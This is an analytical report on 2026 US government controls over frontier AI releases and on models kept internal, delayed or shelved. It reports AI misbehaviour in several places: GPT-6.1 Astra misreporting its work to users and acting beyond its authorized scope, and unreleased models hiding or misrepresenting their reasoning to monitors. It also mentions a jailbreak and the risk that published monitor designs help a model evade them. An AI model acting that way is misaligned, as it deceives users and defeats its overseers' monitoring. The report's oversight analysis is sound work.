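The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June the news site Semafor reported on a letter stating that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Commerce exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. The public did not see the list, but Reddie describes the recipients as major US firms and government agencies.

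Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after shutting it off. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to actively look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would stay restricted to approved US organisations.

The legal controls on Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, as Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) states. Most people still could not use the model, because a privately negotiated undertaking had replaced the controls. A list of models compiled from the legal record alone would therefore have shown Mythos 5 as unrestricted.

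Commerce had not explained what changed between 12 and 30 June. Anthropic might have repaired the safeguard, the government might have secured its systems, or the promise to coordinate on future models might have been what officials wanted. Other developers could not tell from the outcome how to avoid the same order.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the government intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before it happened. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government had asked the company to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and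 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Stan calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company before a launch to restrict it. Officials also tried to persuade Anthropic to pause, and if they did so earlier, this may only have been the first time a company agreed.

The government issued no public order in this case, so nobody had a letter to publish. The news came out within two days because Altman had told employees. If he had told only a few executives, the preview would have looked like OpenAI's own choice, since developers often release models to a small group of customers first. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, and the model's launch page doesn't show whether the government had approved those organisations.

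A version of GPT-5.6 was on sale in Europe by the time of the Hugging Face attack in July, so the preview could have lasted only a few weeks. Neither side appears to have explained why it ended then. Officials might have finished examining the model, or an agreed period might have run out. The names of the approved customers, and of any the government turned down, remain secret.

### The framework of 1 August

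On 3 August an official said that the administration had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An unnamed official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

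Axios nevertheless learned some of the contents from people whom the White House had briefed. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for the text, summarises the reports:

- a covered model is a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, though the framework defines neither "closed-source" nor "advanced" clearly;
- models with open weights are outside the framework;
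- the government's review lasts 30 days, and the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access to it;
- company employees have only restricted access to the model during the review;
- officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

The restriction on employees is new. The executive order does not mention it, and neither California nor the European Union limits internal deployment in this way. A developer that uses its latest model to write code or run experiments could lose a month of that work, so it has a reason to ask for a review late or to argue that the model isn't covered. Excluding open-weight models is odd for a security review, because the government could not undo their release as it did with Fable 5.

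The White House showed the framework to selected companies at meetings on 4 August. The meetings left out most open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

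### Attempts to obtain the text

Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless one of its exemptions applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret.

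In mid-September, the Office of Science and Technology Policy produced the first records, 132 pages with nearly all of their contents blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that Democrats in Congress were also pressing the White House by early October.

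On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which covers 60 pages of records.

| Record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
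|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

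The dates of the 28 messages are the closest thing to a public record of the reviews. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day after Altman spoke to his staff and five weeks before the date on the framework. So officials were choosing who could use unreleased models before they had finished the rules for making those choices. One of the 28 messages is a letter from Commerce that may be Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5.

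The latest message is from 17 September, two weeks after GPT-6 Astra launched. Some of the messages may well concern Astra, given its "Critical" cyber rating, but the list doesn't include the names of models or companies. Readers can't work out the number of reviews from it either, because several messages could concern the same model.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by early November. By early December, the White House does not appear to have published the framework or disclosed its review of any later model, although OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November.

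### Model X under the federal review

Suppose the framework works as Axios described, the company behind Model X takes part, and the NSA designates the model. To give its 40 partners access on 1 April, the company would have to give the government access from about 2 March. Its staff, who have been using Model X since 20 January, would lose some or all of their access for those 30 days. The company and the government would then choose the partners together.

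The public would see none of this. If the partners use the model for their own work, California requires the company to publish a transparency report by 1 April, but the report would not have to mention the federal review. A reader would find a release date and a summary of the company's risk assessments, and might reasonably assume that the company alone had chosen the date and the partners.

The stronger variant, which the company shelves on 1 September, raises a more serious problem. Officials know about the variant only if the company has already asked them to assess it. Outsiders would see nothing, whether the company shelved it on its own initiative or because officials persuaded it to.

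### Reasons for secrecy

The government has a good case for withholding the names of trusted partners. It told Protect Democracy that the names came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted for national security purposes. A published list would also show hackers which organisations have access to an unusually capable model. These reasons do not apply to the criteria for choosing partners, which the Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish.

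There are also reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry the NSA. Protect Democracy accepts these reasons and did not ask for the benchmark.

Withholding the framework itself is harder to justify. The government now claims that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it relies on protects only properly classified information. But the official who spoke to Axios in August treated the framework as unclassified, and the White House had shown it to private companies. Officials may have classified some or all of it since, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. A judge can ask the government which explanation is correct.

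The legal authority for the framework is also secret. The only record the government identified on this point is the draft order from May, which includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Withholding the draft is unremarkable because lawyers' advice is normally privileged. But the government has also not named any statute it relies on, which a government can usually do without disclosing legal advice.

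### Objections to secrecy

Stan objects that a secret framework gives an advantage to the large companies that have read it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) extends the objection to customers, since a company without early access doesn't know what its competitors on the list can do, why it was left out or how to apply. Independent software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners.

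Small developers of closed models have the strongest grievance, because they may one day need a review whose rules their larger competitors helped to discuss. Developers of open models have less to complain about, since the framework reportedly spares them the delay. The large companies bear the main burden of the review but have the advantage of being able to plan for it.

Protect Democracy also objects that Congress can't oversee rules it hasn't seen and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Independent evaluators don't know whether the government tests for failures like the Hugging Face attack, so they can't tell whether their own work duplicates federal tests. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and should not expect the public to assume it is acting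 in good faith.

The Fable 5 case shows what the lack of a standard means in practice. Suppose that Sacks and Anthropic had agreed on every fact about the jailbreak. Outsiders still could not have judged whether the suspension was correct, because no public rule separated a bug that a company should patch from a danger that justified shutting a model off. The Atlantic Council therefore wants the government to publish four things:

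- the capabilities that trigger a review;
- the level of severity that justifies an emergency order;
- the notice that a company gets before an order takes effect;
- the way to appeal against an order or narrow it.

This proposal would allow classified details to stay classified. The Atlantic Council also wants a written finding of harm to reach congressional committees within 48 hours, and emergency orders to expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence.

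The suspension of Fable 5 lasted nineteen days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The written finding would have made more difference, because it would have given legislators the government's evidence by 14 June and required officials to choose between the explanation they gave through Sacks and the one they gave to Axios, or commit to both.

### Whether the voluntary review is a licence in practice

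Transformer concluded from the June order that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. The administration had shown that it could force a model it thought too dangerous off the market, and had done so without formal tests or agreed thresholds. In October, Conner (2026) still described a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect the UK's AI Security Institute.

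The official answer to critics is in section 3(c) of the executive order, which disclaims any mandatory licence, and in the framework's title, which begins with "Voluntary". The White House also presented the June order as a last resort in a single case. This answer is correct about the executive order but leaves out the critics' main point. Commerce did not need the executive order to stop Fable 5, because it used export law, and its letter imposed a licence requirement.

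The critics rely largely on the sequence of events. By the government's account, Anthropic turned down a request on or before 12 June and then received an order. Twelve days later, while Anthropic's models were still shut off, OpenAI was complying with a request the government had made to it. A company in that position would find it hard to regard the request as optional. OpenAI may also have agreed because it shared the government's concern or wanted good relations with it, and the company's public statements don't make its reasons clear.

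Unlike the federal review, a real licensing system would apply to every model above a known threshold, set a deadline for the decision and give reasons for a refusal. Developers need no permission for models the review doesn't cover, and the government is not known to have blocked any model since July. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, citing its own safety standards.

"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what happened to Fable 5 and a plausible one for GPT-5.6, but it is unproven for later models. If a developer released a covered model without a review, the government's response would be the clearest test of whether participation is voluntary. The text of the framework might also settle this, if it specifies what happens to a developer that declines a review.

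Some of the critics do not object to licensing itself. Transformer says that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress has to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off.

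## Models kept internal, restricted, delayed or shelved

Developers publish release documents because they want people to use their models, so a developer that decides not to release a model may publish nothing about it. Most legal duties to report begin only when outsiders get access to the model, and customers notice nothing because the products they already use stay the same.

A decision to withhold a model is harder to check than a release. Anyone can try a released model and dispute the developer's description of it. When a developer says it is withholding a model because the model is dangerous, outsiders can't check that claim against the best evidence, the model itself.

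| Case | Who told the public, and when | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, restricted in February 2019 | OpenAI, when it announced the model | A research paper, sample texts and a small version |
| Claude Mythos Preview, restricted in April 2026 | Anthropic, two weeks after a press leak | Benchmark results and examples of software flaws |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal*, then OpenAI the same day | A description of two failures |
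| Anthropic's next model, delayed from November 2026 | Anthropic, after the delay had begun | A statement that it wanted better security and alignment |
| Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | Anonymous sources, through Axios | The sources' accounts and a few public feats |

### Restricted access

Restricted access tends to leave the fullest record, since the developer has to recruit partners, who can then talk about the model. An early case was GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

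Some researchers accused OpenAI of hype. They could test the accusation because two computer science graduates trained a copy of the model that August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Copying a frontier model of 2026 would cost more.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Fortune* had reported the model's existence in late March, after Anthropic left draft documents in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It named about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and said about 40 other organisations would get the model.

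Anthropic's stated reason for holding back Mythos Preview was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a large jump in cyber capability while the model was still unreleased. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but the company could describe only a few because software makers had not yet fixed most of them.

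For some of the other flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file. Once a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can publish the file, and anyone can check whether it matches the April hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding in April, but not that the model made the discovery without much human help, which is what matters for the decision to restrict the model.

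According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of development, and that it had set aside 24 hours for alignment stress tests before wide internal deployment. Outsiders therefore knew more about this restricted model than about many models on general sale.

OpenAI has relied more on restricting capabilities to certain users. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, security professionals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their teams. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. In April OpenAI expanded the programme and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant it had trained to be more permissive.

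OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra. The "limited set of organizations" on the launch page belonged to a programme called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to keep the model's strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers even after the general release. A list that gave Astra's status only as "general release" would omit this restriction on the abilities that worried OpenAI most.

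OpenAI published its reasons for these restrictions before the launch. In August, it had said only that the model might be rated Critical for cyber capability. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, it said that further tests had led it to give the model that rating. Outsiders could follow how the company's judgment changed as evidence came in, which is rare, but they could not see which organisations had the strongest version or how OpenAI had chosen them.

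### GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, was the first report of the shelved model. Zeff had interviewed Saachi Jain, the executive whose statement OpenAI gave to other outlets that day, so the newspaper and the company are not independent sources on why OpenAI shelved the model.

The two accounts differ slightly. According to the company's statement, as Ray describes it, the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. In the *Journal*, Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to external tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second problem "scope authorization".

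Jain described the direction of the change but not its size, which an outsider would need to judge whether shelving the model was necessary. A model could deceive users more often than its predecessor and still do so only rarely. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on one of OpenAI's tests for overstepping, so a single failure by its successor would count as a decline.

Zeff also reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, within days or weeks, and that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing, which partly explains how the decision started but does not show who made it.

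Jain said OpenAI wanted its model development to be safe inside the company as well as in its products. That leaves open whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after 28 September.

The stated reasons are fairly credible. OpenAI had recently called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, so it was embarrassing to admit that the next version was more deceptive. The press also had the story before OpenAI announced anything, which makes a publicity campaign less likely.

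However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the shelving became public. If the company already expected to have a better model that soon, the decision cost it only a few weeks of sales, though that wouldn't mean the safety concerns were false.

### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed several delays in an essay calling for legislation to slow AI development. Three of them bear on who can use Anthropic's models:

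- Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January;
- it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that screen for misuse;
- it put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring.

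The six weeks applied to pretraining, as shown by the paragraph of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The pause in general releases depended on the classifiers and had no fixed end. News reports did not clearly distinguish these decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the release of an existing model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the pause in general releases. A researcher who relied on Johnson's article might record that a release had been postponed to January, a date Anthropic had not promised.

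Amodei gave different reasons for the delays. He said the pretraining delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no safety or security incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted that delay. This denial is useful because it is specific enough for an investigator or a former employee to contradict.

Anthropic paused releases because the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it believes more capable models require. To check this, an outsider would need to know the standard and how far the classifiers fell short of it. The pause is also hard to observe, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 that same month and might have had no further releases in December even without a pause.

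Anthropic at least disclosed the pretraining delay while it was still going on, but it had been slower to disclose other pauses in the summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered a 1 September company blog post about those pauses, which followed three incidents disclosed in July. Anthropic had stopped outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models, briefly stopped its own tests of them, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time the public heard about the pauses.

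Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thought it should go further. Lifland, whose organisation, the AI Futures Project, has been studying how to pace AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international coordination. The two assessments are compatible, because six weeks can erase much of a company's lead over a rival and still be a tiny part of the time Lifland thinks is needed.

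### Unreleased models inside the companies

A model that its developer never meant to sell has no planned release date, so nobody can report that it missed one, as they can with a shelved or delayed model. Much of what the public knows about these models comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

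The sources told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed it was safe to release them. The sources said these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. They also said the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and that some insiders wanted them to stop training new ones.

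Two dozen sources is a large number for a news story, so an invented or isolated complaint is unlikely. But they are a small share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to call a reporter. Mills did not name the sources or the models, so readers can't tell how many of the accounts concern the same model or whether the problems are equally serious at both companies.

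Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also involved in the attack on Hugging Face. These public cases show that the companies have stronger models than they sell and that such models can cause harm, but not that the latest ones are too dangerous ever to release. That claim is a forecast about safeguards that don't exist yet.

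Mills printed replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company disputed the central claim in its reply. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is responsible for training and its own use of models as well as for what it releases. Anthropic's spokesperson also mentioned delays to pretraining, so part of Amodei's announcement was public six days before the essay.

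If companies keep their best models internal, the documents they publish at release will describe the second-best. Some sources saw keeping models internal as a solution, since companies could still sell products that use frontier models for science or business without giving customers the models themselves. Governments would then depend heavily on confidential reports, such as California's summaries of internal use, and the public would need documents about internal models, which companies don't yet publish regularly.

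### What developers could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues, four researchers at MATS Research in Berkeley, propose the contents of such a document. They define an internally deployed model broadly, as one that does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems. A model counts even if customers can use it too. If the definition covered only models that the developer alone can use, a company could stop reporting on a model by selling access to it.

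Their list has 15 questions in four categories.

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on AI research tasks; share of internal computing | Shows how fast AI research is becoming automated | Reveals strategy and may spur rivals to race | Short delays, rounded figures, confidential reports |
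| Usage | Tasks; time the model works without supervision; share of training changes that experts review | Shows how much damage an error could do | Reveals working methods and attracts criticism | Outline for the public, details for trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; stress tests; results of misalignment tests | Lets outsiders find weaknesses | Helps attackers or a misaligned model evade safeguards | Redaction and secure transfer of documents |
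| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; responses to bad behaviour | Shows whether anybody is in control | Exposes weak procedures | Public summaries and confidential reviews |

The capability questions are partly about computing power because a model can do more when it has more computing time to answer. If a developer shifts a large share of its computing to internal models, outsiders can infer that those models have become useful, even without seeing them. Charnock and colleagues also want to know whether an internal model is a variant of a public one. Knowing this would indicate what safety training the internal model probably had and help researchers trace a behaviour from one generation of models to the next.

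The usage questions concern the harm that an internal model could do before anyone noticed. For example, if a model edits the code that trains its successor and experts review only a tenth of the changes, most flaws would get no expert review, and some could end up in a product that millions of people use. Developers may not want to publish such a low review rate. Charnock and colleagues admit that summaries can limit the embarrassment but can't stop a regulator from finding the practice alarming.

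Safety mitigations can be divided into alignment practices and safeguards. Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, and a company can usually describe them without showing anyone how to defeat them. Safeguards catch particular violations, so publishing the exact design of a monitor could help a model or an attacker evade it. Public reports could therefore describe alignment practices in detail and safeguards only in outline, while evaluators and regulators receive the remaining details.

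A company that must publish the weaknesses it finds in its governance has a reason not to look for them. It might also point to a competitor with worse procedures and conclude that its own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers agree to keep their findings confidential, which should make companies more willing to be examined. But the public would then learn only that a review took place, not how the company did.

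For companies unwilling to answer all 15 questions, the paper picks four that combine a large benefit with a small burden:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how would it respond to them?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

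Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, because a card appears only with a release and may leave out work unrelated to the released model. A developer would publish the report at least every 90 days, and whenever its internal use of models changed significantly. The researchers expect most of the effort to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Later reports could reuse the summaries it already prepares for California, with sensitive parts removed.

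Companies already publish some of this information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a short section on internal deployment, about 27 pages on monitorability (how easily people can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions), and about five that use records of staff working with Codex to forecast how the model might misbehave. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, OpenAI gave far more space to safety mitigations than to its own use of the model. The GPT-6.2 card also has a section on internal deployment. The overview OpenAI published on 18 November describes only the company's general practice for testing and monitoring internal models.

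Anthropic has disclosed figures that other companies might consider sensitive. Charnock and colleagues cite its statement that Mythos Preview made staff four times as productive on average. Outsiders can learn a lot about internal use from this figure, and publishing it reveals few secrets, but Anthropic supplied it and outsiders can't easily check it.

The proposal by Charnock and colleagues leaves out some information needed to track release decisions. They considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at one time and how long each has lasted, but gave these questions a lower priority. They also don't ask why a developer has kept a model to itself. A company could answer all 15 questions for its internal models as a group without revealing that a particular model exists.

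In the Model X example, staff begin to use the model on 20 January. Under the proposal, the company would publish a report then if it considered the change significant. Otherwise the model would first appear in the next regular report, by about 20 April. Either way, readers would learn before the general release on 1 June that the company had a more capable internal model and what work it did. The stronger variant that the company shelves in September would appear only if staff used it for privileged work, and the company would not have to report the cancelled launch.

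The other difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is verifying what developers report. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that regulators can later use against them. This argument is more convincing for a model that eventually goes on sale, because outsiders can then compare it with the earlier description. If a model never leaves the company, regulators could use the record this way only after someone gained access to the company or leaked the truth.

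### Commercial reasons for holding a model back

A company that withholds a model on safety grounds may also be saving money or computing power, or attracting attention. The Next Web's timeline of what it calls Anthropic's safety paradox includes the company's warnings, its refusal to release its most powerful model, its later decision to release that model, and its plans to sell shares. The sequence is grounds for suspicion but doesn't establish a motive. A company that meant the original warning would also do what Anthropic did, which was to release Fable 5 with strong safeguards and keep Mythos 5 restricted.

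Cost is the simplest rival explanation. Mythos Preview was presumably expensive to run, since Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of its best public model. But a company can pass high costs on to customers, so one limited only by cost would be expected to offer a small, expensive release to anyone willing to pay. Showing that cost was decisive would require the company's estimates of running costs and revenue, and ideally a release that came soon after the model got cheaper to run and before its safeguards improved.

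A shortage of computing capacity is a stronger alternative explanation, because every chip that serves a new model is unavailable to existing customers. Tight usage limits on current products would be a sign of a shortage, as would a general release that followed the opening of a data centre. A shortage could in principle also explain Anthropic's pretraining delay, if the chips for the run were not going to be ready until January anyway. An auditor could settle that by inspecting delivery records and the original training schedule, without publishing them. The figures that Charnock and colleagues want on the share of computing used internally would also help.

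Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, since a company that calls a model too dangerous to sell is also claiming that the model is very good. This motive fits the cases where a company announced its own restraint, such as Mythos Preview and the November delays. It fits GPT-6.1 Astra badly, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic waited until September to disclose its summer pauses. A wish for publicity can also be the reason a company announced a decision without being the reason it made that decision.

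In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, acknowledged accusations that the company was engaging in hype and seeking rules that favour it, and replied that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". He added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which costs more than making a statement. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not reliable enough to release safely.

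Employees who spoke to Mills feared the opposite, that executives would put profit first and release models that should stay internal. A commercial motive can lead a company to release a new model or withhold it, depending on whether it has the chips to serve the model and how close its rivals are.

Most such decisions probably have more than one reason, so it helps to ask whether the company would have decided differently if the safety results had been good. The best evidence is documents written before the decision: the standard the model had to meet, its results, and any memo weighing the launch against its cost. Without these documents, outsiders can look at what changed when the delay ended. Anthropic's explanation will look much stronger if it resumes general releases after publishing better classifier results, measured against a standard it has also published. If releases resume when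 new computing capacity arrives and the classifiers have hardly changed, the commercial explanation will look much stronger instead.

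## What outside evaluators and employees can see and say

The documents that would explain a release decision stay inside the company, but its employees and the outside evaluators it lets in can see some of them. The company has a lot of control over what either group tells the public. METR's agreements with Anthropic have let the company edit, redact or block the findings, and an employee who shares confidential material can lose their job.

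### The terms of access

METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows what such an agreement covers. Before the release, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model and its reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of the team that follows AI research capabilities. METR ran a few tests of its own but names Anthropic's information as a primary basis for the assessment (METR, 2026). It mostly interpreted Anthropic's self-reported data, which someone who sees METR's name in the system card might not realize.

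The terms have varied, even between one evaluator and one developer within ten weeks.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, published 1 September | The model for ten business days, 212 benchmark scores, one interview | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Review of a risk report's section on misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact | No redactions, minor changes |
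| Assessment of AI research, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Redact anything non-public | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

The veto is the most worrying of these rights because its use would be invisible. Readers know Anthropic had one in October only because *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed it. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public would probably never have known the review existed. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them.

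In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like" access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

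### Testing a model and auditing a decision

A test shows how one version of a model behaved on certain tasks. To audit a release decision, an evaluator would compare the developer's evidence with its safety framework, then compare both with what the executives did. The evaluator would need the test results, the memo recommending the release and the names of the people who approved it, but might not need to use the model.

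METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but does not examine who approved a release. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

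METR judged this evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because later tests had shown that the model could not do research and development in key fields. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 by then, so the review could correct the record but not affect the release. In its updated review, METR (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

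### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. The answer affects release decisions because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such a speed-up. It also indicates how quickly the company's internal models could move ahead of the ones outsiders can use.

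METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two or three full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

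Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That date marks the start of wide internal deployment, which customers can't observe. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or get access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own measurements of them.

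METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, and its team was not unanimous.

Much of the published case comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR divided the rate at which the score rose after October 2025 by the rate at which it rose before:

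acceleration = (points per year after) ÷ (points per year before)

The ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

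Including other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

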